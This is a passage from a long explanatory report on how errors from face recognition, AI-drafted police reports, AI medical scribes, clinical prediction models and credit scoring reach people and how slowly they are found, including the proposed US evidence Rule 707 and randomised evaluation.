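Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026 without a vote. Arbuthnot had met the minister and believed she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Such rules can set deadlines for disclosure and challenges, but they probably cannot abolish a common-law presumption, so the withdrawal left the presumption in place. Chakrabarti said that much would depend on the detail of the rules and the guidance to prosecutors, and she expected the campaigners to stay involved in the discussions.

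### Arrests after face recognition matches

Horizon's figures were the main evidence in court. Police usually use face recognition much earlier in a case, to find leads. The software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns a ranked list of similar faces. If the offender is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Searching a larger database produces more false matches. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million photographs will produce about ten false matches.

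Police are supposed to confirm the lead with other evidence, and they often do this by showing a witness the suspect's photograph. This is a weak check, because the program chose the person for looking like the offender. A witness who picks out the same face may only be repeating the program's mistake.

Lawsuits and press investigations have documented several wrongful arrests in the United States that began this way. After watches were stolen from a Detroit shop in October 2018, a police search in March 2019 returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up. Officers arrested him in front of his family in January 2020. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. The false match was already ten months old when he was arrested, so his time in custody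 was only a small part of the delay in discovering the error.

Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in February 2019, after police wrongly linked him to a theft at a hotel and an escape by car. He found a receipt for a money transfer that placed him about 30 miles away, but prosecutors did not drop the charges until November. Randal Reid, a Georgia man, spent six days in jail in late 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. His lawyer sent the police pictures that showed differences between him and the thief.

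All three men had evidence from outside the software, which cleared them within hours or months, not decades. An alibi works quickly because nobody has to understand the program. A receipt, a phone's location or a shift record can show that the suspect was somewhere else, whatever the program returned. But this kind of evidence disappears over time. Shops record over their camera footage, and few people can say where they were on an ordinary afternoon a year ago.

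A guilty plea can stop the search for such evidence. Parks had earlier convictions and faced a long sentence if he lost at trial, and he has said he considered a plea deal. If he had taken one, the police would have closed the case and no court would have examined the match. Nearly all US felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so errors could easily stay hidden this way. Defendants may also never learn that police used face recognition, because the police report may mention only the witness who picked them out.

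The known arrests, like exonerations, can't tell us the error rate. The *Washington Post* had counted at least eight in the United States by January 2025, and journalists have reported more since, but nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many innocent people lacked an alibi. The known cases also overrepresent people whose innocence was easy to prove, so their short times in custody probably understate how long such errors typically last.

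### Police reports drafted by AI

AI can also shape the written record that the rest of a case depends on. Axon, a body camera maker, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft a report from the transcript. The officer fills in gaps, corrects the draft and signs it.

Because the software works from sound, its draft can attribute words to the wrong person or miss something that everyone at the scene could see. Such an error can remain in the report, which the prosecutor may read before deciding on charges and the defence lawyer may rely on when recommending a plea. If the case reaches trial a year later, the officer will probably reread the report before giving evidence and may then remember the incident as the report describes it.

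Absurd mistakes in AI-drafted police reports are the least dangerous because they are easier to notice than plausible ones. In Heber City, Utah, a draft police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept AI-drafted reports for the time being. They mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene.

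Published evaluations provide little evidence about this risk. In a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues measured how long officers took to write reports and found that the software did not make them faster. A study of late harm would instead have to compare signed reports with the video, count the false statements that officers had missed, and follow those cases to their outcome.

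Some states now require police to disclose when a report contains AI-generated text. Utah passed such a law in 2025, which also requires the officer to certify that they have checked the report. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. Axon had designed Draft One not to store that draft. Without it, a defence lawyer can see from the disclosure that AI was used, but cannot tell whether a disputed sentence came from the officer or the software.

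### Proposed Rule 707

The US federal court rules for expert witnesses do not clearly cover software. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how a witness who merely "pressed the button" could present a face recognition result without knowing how the program works. Because the witness offers no expert opinion, the judge might not apply Rule 702, and the other side cannot cross-examine the program.

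The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reprints the text. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to pass the four tests of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

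The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many opponents thought the rule would solve a problem that hardly exists. One written statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) cited a view that parties were unlikely ever to offer such technical evidence without an expert, because it would be too risky for their case. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the US Department of Justice as writing that the rule "would serve little purpose". The department's representative argued at the committee's May 2026 meeting that judges can already demand an expert when they need one.

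Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing this evidence in their cases. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, gave the example of data from a seized phone. A plain copy of the phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships is doing an analyst's work. The law professor Andrea Roth added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness, with no Rule 702 test. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* similarly argues that parties should not be able to use AI to get around the safeguards for human experts.

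This is mostly a disagreement about how often such evidence appears, which is hard to settle because unchallenged evidence leaves little trace in published rulings. The defenders are better placed than most to notice it. Horizon also suggests that waiting for a clear record of errors can take until after hundreds of convictions.

Critics also worried that the rule might let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, supported the rule's goals but argued that its wording would encourage parties to present unreliable output. Because the rule covers AI evidence offered without an expert, parties might take it as permission not to call one.

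The committee redrafted the rule to try to meet this objection. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and independent studies that show a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances. The new version also requires advance notice to the other side, drops the exemption for simple instruments and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence".

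An explanatory note lists what a judge should usually consider: whether the training data represented the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether the other side and independent evaluators can get access to it, and what records it keeps. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable, though the party can overcome this with an expert and good validation studies. These are sensible criteria, and the Post Office would have had trouble meeting several of them.

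However, the redraft would probably not have covered Horizon. The redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon added up transactions. The narrower wording keeps emails and faxes out of the rule, as many commenters wanted, but it also excludes ordinary software whose errors can lead to wrongful convictions just as easily.

Rule 707 is also limited to evidence at trial, and most convictions follow guilty pleas. The federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to arrest warrants, bail or sentencing, where face recognition leads and risk scores like OxRec's are often used. Most US criminal cases are in state courts, which often model their rules on the federal ones but do not have to. Rule 707 might therefore improve the few cases that are already the most carefully examined.

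On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft yet. It wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn, and to consider the rule together with a draft on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or documents that a party presents as genuine). In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge, though the survey would miss any deepfake convincing enough to go unchallenged. Bloomberg Law calculated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

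Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the October symposium is meant to decide whether the two drafts are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. The committee scheduled its meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) still described judges as considering changes.

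The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project over concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. It is unclear whether the article describes the mood before or after the October meeting. The advisers need the parent committee's approval to publish a new draft, and that committee next meets on 5 January 2027.

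## How does an error in a medical record turn into later harm?

Doctors use *AI scribes* to record consultations and draft clinical notes, much as similar programs draft police reports from body camera audio. The doctor checks and signs each note. Other doctors, insurers and software developers may rely on it for years, and few of them can find out what the patient said.

### How one false diagnosis spreads

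In the summer of 2024, an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, drafted a note that wrongly recorded a patient as having diabetes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the errors that doctors reported during a two-month pilot, with a severity of 4 out of 5. The doctor noticed the mistake, but a busier one might have signed the draft and left the false diagnosis in the patient's record.

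The diagnosis would probably reach other notes within weeks. Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one, and they summarise old notes in referral letters. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that a scribe's error can spread this way to later notes, referrals, orders, disease registries and other AI tools' summaries. Copying also makes an error look better supported. A specialist who sees diabetes recorded in four notes by three doctors may count four confirmations, although all four come from one recording.

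The error is next copied into a billing code. Some scribes suggest these codes, according to Medical Economics (2026). Hospitals check codes mostly against the note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes a scribe pilot at UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, where professional coders found that the share of diagnosis codes supported by the note had fallen from 79% to 35%. The scribe's template had stopped pulling in the diagnoses that doctors had entered, and a new template fixed the problem within weeks. Checking codes against the note would miss the false diabetes diagnosis, because it appears in both.

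A diagnosis code can affect money and benefits long after the visit. Private Medicare plans in the United States receive higher payments for members with diabetes, so they have little financial reason to question the diagnosis. Life and disability insurers often ask for an applicant's medical records, and may charge more or refuse cover. Someone who applies ten years after the visit might learn of the entry only then. A missing entry can do more damage than a false one in a claim for disability benefits. Another draft in the Davis pilot left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, the kind of evidence officials look for when deciding whether someone is too ill to work. There seem to be no published figures on how often scribe errors affect such decisions.

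Developers also train new models on notes and codes. One false diabetes label among millions hardly matters, but a scribe that thousands of clinics use may repeat the same kind of mistake, and a model can learn a repeated mistake as if it were a medical pattern. Testing the model on records from the same clinics won't reveal this, because the labels used to score it contain the same mistakes. Labels taken from radiology reports have the same weakness. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call scribes a "gateway technology" because they shape what later systems receive.

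If a medical record wrongly says that a patient has diabetes, a doctor might prescribe a drug the patient doesn't need, or blame diabetes for numb feet and not look for the real cause. A normal blood sugar result should expose the error, but a doctor who trusts the record may take the result as a sign that the treatment is working.

### Errors in records that people wrote

Errors spread through medical records long before AI scribes existed. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text duplicated earlier notes. Much of that copying was probably harmless. But in 2013, Hardeep Singh and colleagues examined 190 diagnostic errors in US primary care and found that doctors had copied earlier notes into the record of the visit in 14 cases. Mistakes in the copied text contributed to the diagnostic error in five of those.

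Patients find some errors themselves. In 2020, Sigall Bell and colleagues published a survey of patients at three US health systems that let people read their notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those patients considered it serious. Wrong diagnoses were among the most common very serious mistakes. Only about a fifth of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to do so, so the true share could be lower.

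Patients have already found scribe errors this way. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found the false claim in a medical letter. She could spot it because she knew what she had taken. Patients are much less likely to notice a wrong test value or a symptom that the note leaves out.

It is unclear whether AI scribes make more mistakes than doctors who write their own notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and the average number of such differences per note was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This is a strict standard, since a good short note leaves things out. Another paper by the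 same researchers cites direct comparisons between AI and human notes, two of which favour the human notes. In one, a scribe vendor found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. In the other, raters scored human notes above those of 11 AI scribes on every measure of quality.

### Error rates in AI scribes' notes

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give very different error rates, partly because they looked for errors in different ways. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues tested two commercial AI scribes by having researchers and trainee doctors read aloud scripts based on 11 real visits. Taylor and colleagues asked the doctors in the Davis pilot to rate drafts from their own visits. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations through three commercial products,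 mostly in August 2026.

| Study | Notes checked | Who looked for errors | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Trainee doctors who had read out the scripts | 70% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Doctors who had seen the patients | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI models | 31% |

Omissions were the most common error in the first two studies. They made up 83% of errors for one of Biro's products and 54% for the other, and they appeared in 18% of the Davis drafts. Another 11.5% of the Davis drafts contained something the scribe had invented. Most errors were minor, but doctors judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) could have led to serious harm if left uncorrected.

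In the *One note in three* audit, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who later suspected a heart attack might then withhold aspirin. In the simulations for *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe made the opposite error and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having none. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

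The 31% figure depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. One AI model listed possible errors, two models from different companies had to reject any they could justify rejecting, and a third model settled disagreements. When the researchers gave one of the models a lenient instruction on a fifth of the notes, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who reviewed a small sample without knowing the verdicts accepted 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also accepted all 13 rejected ones. The strict count is therefore probably too low, unless the clinicians tended to agree with anything the software had flagged. However, the scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 25%. The researchers work for a company that sells AI evaluation tools.

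### How many errors clinicians catch

Hospitals rely on the doctor who signs the note to catch these errors, but none of the three studies measured how many remained after signing. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use scribes, argues that the same gap exists across the published research, which mostly measures time and workload.

In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited drafts, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The total number that entered with one could be lower than 60, because doctors probably leave good drafts alone, or higher, because a doctor can edit one sentence and miss the error in the next.

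Careful checking can remove errors from medical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study of dictated notes in which human checking cut the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. But professional transcriptionists corrected those notes before the doctors saw them, and that step is usually missing when doctors use AI scribes.

Doctors working alone seem to do worse. In a 2025 simulation by Biro's group, 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and sent 35% to 45% of the replies that contained planted errors without editing them. *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, a blog post by janbeger, describes a 2026 trial in which 44 doctors with AI training diagnosed test cases. Their accuracy was 73.3% when the AI's advice contained planted errors and 84.9% when it did not. Both experiments tested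 whether doctors correct a plausible AI draft or suggestion, though neither involved scribes.

Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Having a second AI model check the note doesn't yet solve this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a model to compare a note with its transcript. The models were fairly good at spotting added or altered facts but close to chance on missing ones. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check each against the note helped, but the better version of this method found only 37% of the notes with an omission.

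### What the randomised trials measured

Researchers have also tested scribes in randomised trials, which can show what a scribe changes because chance decides who gets it. In the largest trial described here, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Time spent writing notes, the main outcome, fell by 9.5% relative to the control group with one scribe and did not change significantly with the other. Surveys suggested modest improvements in burnout. Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event.

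The Wisconsin trial ran for 24 weeks with 66 doctors and other clinicians, and its main outcome was their well-being. Scribes reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a smaller trial in which 18 emergency doctors compared two products for note quality and ease of use.

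None of these studies followed patients long enough to detect late harm. A false diagnosis recorded in the last week of the Los Angeles trial would have had almost no time to cause an injury before the trial ended. The Wisconsin trial also started three groups of clinicians on the scribe six weeks apart, so by the end no group was left without it for comparison. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the Los Angeles researchers want longer studies that measure health outcomes.

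Routine reporting is unlikely to fill the gap. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device, so reporting systems for faulty devices generally do not cover them.

### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Hospitals also use AI to predict which patients will deteriorate, and even an accurate record can mislead them about how well the AI works. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, is 40%. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations, so the hospital's records show 10 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, a precision of 10%.

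The model is as accurate as before, but it appears to raise 90 false alarms instead of 60. If doctors had ignored every alert, the measured precision would have stayed at 40%, so a hospital that compared two models on precision might keep the one whose alerts doctors ignored. Treatment-altered outcomes like these are easier to overlook than a lender's selective labels because the hospital sees an outcome for every patient.

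Retraining on these records can turn the measurement error into harm. The new model estimates a 10% risk for patients like these, so if the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts for them stop. Unless doctors spot the danger themselves, 40 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate, 30 more than with the old model. Adding an equal number of records from before the alerts began raises the estimate only to 25%, still too low to trigger an alert. Retraining again on records of the new deteriorations might restore the alerts, but only after those patients had been harmed.

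Akhil Vaid and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023, when they simulated the use of prediction models on about 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one round of retraining, the models had lost 9% to 39% of their specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model does not flag.

The opposite distortion can occur if doctors treat a patient less intensively because a model predicts death. The patient may die as a result, which makes the prediction look correct.

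Recording who received treatment helps only partly. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated and untreated patients differ from the start. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the hospital has no untreated patients to compare them with.

### Randomised deployment

One remedy is to switch a new tool on for a random half of patients, doctors or wards for a few weeks or months. In the example, the hospital would run the model on everyone but show doctors the alert for only half of the flagged patients. Among 100 patients with hidden alerts, about 40 would deteriorate. This 40% is the model's precision under usual care, in which doctors catch some cases without an alert. Among 100 patients with visible alerts, about 10 would deteriorate, so the alerts would prevent about 30 deteriorations. That estimate is rough because the groups are small, with a 95% confidence interval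 of about 19 to 41. Developers could then retrain the model on the group with hidden alerts.

Lukac, quoted by UCLA Health, says the Los Angeles scribe trial, which ran within routine care, can serve as a model for evaluating other AI tools. Health IT Answers' *Translational AI* reports that there have been roughly 100 randomised trials of AI in healthcare, compared with thousands of papers on models, and that not all the trials had positive results.

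The main ethical objection to randomising alerts is that the hospital would withhold a warning about a patient whom its own software flags as in danger. This objection is serious if there is already good evidence that the alert helps, but often there isn't, and alerts can do harm. In 2021 Perry Wilson and colleagues published a trial of automatic alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. The alerts made no difference overall, but at the two non-teaching hospitals 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the control group. That result comes from a small part of the trial and may be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that patients in the control group are worse off. A hospital could also show every alert for patients at very high risk and randomise only the less certain cases, though it would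 then learn nothing new about the very high-risk patients.

Patients may also object to being enrolled in an experiment without being asked. The Wisconsin trial was easier to justify than most. Patients agreed to the recording, clinicians consented to the research, and the hospital had already bought the scribe for routine use. The hospital could not have given everyone access at once, so randomizing the order deprived no one of much. A trial that withholds warnings about patients' health needs much stronger safeguards, including independent monitoring and rules for stopping early.

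The main practical objections to trials are cost and speed. *Translational AI* concedes that no hospital can run a trial of every model in every setting. A vendor may also update its product before the results appear. The article argues that AI still needs evidence, like any other tool in healthcare. Trials get cheaper once a hospital has the systems to run them. NYU Langone Health in New York completed ten randomised tests of routine procedures in the first year of such a programme. Hospitals could reserve new trials for major updates and high-risk uses. Doctors may also learn from the alerts and start treating control patients differently. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients.

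A short trial cannot detect most late harm by the time it ends. If a tool raised the rate of a serious injury from one in 1,000 patients to two in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and it would have to follow them until the injuries appeared. Hospitals could keep the list of who was in which group and compare the patients' records years later, even if everyone had received the tool in the meantime. Later use would make the comparison less clear, but errors that entered the record during the trial could still show up. The hardest part may be getting the data, because patients change hospitals and insurers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google researchers, calls for monitoring to extend to long-term health outcomes but warns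 that separate data systems may limit it.

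## How do mistakes in credit scores and credit files come to light?

Lenders rely on credit files and credit scores. A *credit file* records a person's debts and payments. An entry can be false on the day it appears, and the person can spot the mistake by reading the file. A *credit score* is a prediction, calculated mostly from the file, of how likely the person is to repay. It can be wrong even if every entry in the file is true, and the only way to test it is to see whether the person repays.

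### Files, scores and who can contest them

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep credit files on most adults in the United States. Banks, card issuers and debt collectors send them data on accounts and missed payments, and the companies add bankruptcies and other public records. False entries appear when a lender sends the wrong data, a company mixes up two people with similar names, or a thief borrows in someone else's name. According to Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), insurers, employers and landlords use the files too, so one false entry can affect decisions at several institutions.

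To build a score, a developer takes the files of past borrowers as they stood on a certain date, checks which borrowers later fell behind, and fits a formula that links the two.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for this industry, explains in *How long does information stay on my credit report?* that most negative entries can stay on a report for seven years and bankruptcies for up to ten. A false entry that nobody notices in that time usually drops off the report, after which nobody is likely to discover it. Its effects can last much longer, for example if the person took out a 30-year mortgage at a higher rate because of it.

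US law lets people dispute an entry in their credit file. The company that keeps the file then has 30 days to correct, delete or confirm the entry, or 45 if the person sends more evidence during that time. People have no similar way to dispute a prediction, because an applicant who was refused a loan can't prove that they would have repaid it.

In 2022 a fault at Equifax produced wrong scores from correct files. A code change on 17 March made some scoring models calculate the time since events such as late payments using a fixed date instead of the current one. By the time Equifax corrected it on 8 April, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). Checking their files would not have revealed the error. Equifax later measured the damage by analysing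 how scores had shifted. This analysis needs no repayment data, so routinely comparing scores before and after each code change could probably have caught the fault on the first day.

### How many files contain errors

The best study of file errors is still the one the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in December 2012. The researchers recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them review their reports from all three credit reporting companies, 2,968 in total. Participants disputed any error that might matter, and the researchers then compared the participants' new reports and scores with the old ones.

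About one in four participants found an error that might affect their score, and one in five got at least one report changed. Scores changed for 13% of participants. For 5%, the error was serious enough that it might have affected whether they got credit or what they paid for it, according to the FTC's summary. Only one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

Other figures from the same period are lower, partly because they are percentages of reports rather than of people. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a document on the Utah legislature's website, gives the FTC's rate of serious errors as 2.2% of reports. That is consistent with 5% of people having such an error, since each person has three reports and often only one is wrong. The document also cites a 2011 study by the Policy & Economic Research Council, in which under 1% of reports had a correction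 that raised the score by 25 points or more.

The FTC's method could miss errors because the participant had to notice the mistake and the company had to agree to change the file. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some may have been mistaken, but any real errors among them would never appear in a count of corrections. The study also did not establish how long the errors had been in the files, so it can't show how long they took to be discovered.

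Nobody seems to have repeated the study on this scale. In 2024 Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their files, and 44% of those who managed to reported an error. For 27%, the error concerned a debt, which matters more than a misspelled name. In a nationally representative survey a year earlier, only 11% of people who had ever checked their report said they had found an error. The volunteers may have been more likely to suspect a problem, but they had also just been asked to look for one, while survey respondents were relying on memory. Neither figure is a reliable error rate for the whole population.

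### Why a known error can stay in the file

Finding an error does not always lead to a correction. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month when the CFPB investigated it. For most disputes about debts, Equifax sent the lender or debt collector a form with one or two numeric codes and any documents from the consumer, and received a two-digit code in reply. In the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without any review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it, so the lender or collector usually decided whether its own report was wrong.

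Errors that Equifax had deleted could also reappear. If a debt collector sold a debt that had been removed from someone's file, the buyer could report it again, and Equifax's matching rules might not link it to the deleted entry. Equifax agreed to change its procedures and pay $15 million, without admitting most of the findings.

Complaints to the regulator have since risen sharply. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025, or 88% of all complaints it received. Companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received with non-financial relief, such as a correction, and 51% with only an explanation. These numbers cannot be used to estimate how many files are wrong, because one person can complain about several companies at once, and firms that charge people to remove negative entries, including accurate ones,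 send complaints in bulk.

Even so, about 52% of complaints sent to the three companies between January 2024 and June 2025 concerned an error or a poor investigation that the consumer said they had already raised with the company, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). The companies often disagree. Equifax, for example, confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases in the same period. By mid-2025 all three were taking more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint.

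The chance of a correction also seems to depend on enforcement. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, after new leadership at the CFPB froze investigations and dropped cases. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which was bound by the order, showed no similar decline. The companies blame illegitimate complaints, and TransUnion says it now sends some of them through a different channel. That may explain part of the fall, but more than 1% of Experian's complaints probably deserved a correction.

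Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed, had her former husband's $240,000 student loan on her file. Her score fell by about 85 points. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she did not owe the money, but several rounds of disputes failed and she sued all three companies in January 2026. The error came to light quickly, and almost all of the delay was in trying to get it corrected.

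The public data are also getting worse. The FTC's count of credit report complaints fell by 93% for 2025 because the CFPB had stopped sharing its data, *Money* found. The CFPB now also tells people that they must dispute an error with the credit reporting companies before filing a complaint, to stop what it considers misuse of the complaint system. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* calls this a deliberate barrier. If people follow the CFPB's instruction, complaints will fall whether or not the files improve.

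### How lenders test a score

To check whether a score was right, a lender has to define default and decide how long to wait for it. A common definition is a payment at least 90 days late. The waiting time, or *performance window*, is often 12 to 24 months from the date of the score. Under these rules, a borrower who falls 60 days behind and catches up counts as not having defaulted, and so does one who stops paying in month 25.

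The window may be much shorter than the loan. Many US subprime mortgages in the mid-2000s had a low fixed rate for two years and a higher, variable rate after that. A 24-month window on such a loan closes just as the payments rise. Loans that haven't defaulted by then are right censored, and treating them as successes makes the score look better than it is.

A lender may also replace a model before testing it properly. Suppose a developer builds a model at the end of 2026 with a 24-month window, so the newest loans it can learn from date from the end of 2024. If the model goes into use in early 2027, the first loans it scores will not complete their window until early 2029, and a five-year car loan among them will run until 2032. The lender might well switch to a newer model in 2028. In the meantime it can use early missed payments as a surrogate outcome, but it may never find out how well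 the old model predicted repayment over the full life of the loans.

Loan terms can also change the outcome, much as treatment does in a hospital, because charging risky borrowers more makes them more likely to default.

### What happens to refused applicants

Waiting longer does not reveal whether the people a lender turned down would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 6,000, and 4% of those (240 people) default. If everyone had been approved, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.4% (240 people), if all 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid, to 42.4% (4,240 people), if none would have. The lender's own repayment data are consistent with any rate in this range.

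A lender only learns whether an applicant repays if it approves the loan, a problem known as selective labels. It finds out about a bad loan within a year or two, but it never finds out that it refused someone who would have repaid. Later models are then trained on data that leaves these people out.

Lenders try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, which is called *reject inference*. The simplest method counts them all as defaulters. Other methods score them with a model fitted to approved borrowers, or give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble them. These methods mostly assume that the recorded data explain who got a loan. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that if staff also acted on something they didn't record, such as a worrying phone call, the estimate depends on expert judgement and can't be tested.

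*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) checks such methods against a rare kind of data. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of these, 66% defaulted, meaning they went at least three months without paying, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had approved in the usual way. Because Monedo usually approved 20% to 40% of applicants, these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it would have refused would have defaulted, and that perhaps one in five would have repaid.

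The random sample allowed the researchers to see which methods worked. Counting all refused applicants as defaulters made the model much worse, lowering its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, from 0.80 to 0.67. Most other established methods had little effect on the AUC. The researchers' own method, which labels only those refused applicants whose outcomes it can predict with fair confidence, raised the AUC to 0.82.

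The researchers made more progress on evaluation. Testing a model only on approved customers typically misestimated its AUC by 0.12. They instead gave each refused applicant a random outcome, using an earlier score as the probability of default, calculated the AUC, and averaged it over many repetitions. This cut the typical error at Monedo to 0.01, which they could measure only because of the random loans. But the method depends on the old scores being roughly right, and in simulations it became less accurate when staff overruled the model for unrecorded reasons.

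### What a random sample costs

The lender in the example could do the same by lending to 400 of its 4,000 refused applicants, chosen at random. Suppose 80 of them (20%) default. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate among all refused applicants is then about 16% to 24%. Adding the 240 known defaults gives a rate of 10.4% among all applicants, with a range of 8.8% to 12.0%. That range is about three percentage points wide, compared with 40 without the sample.

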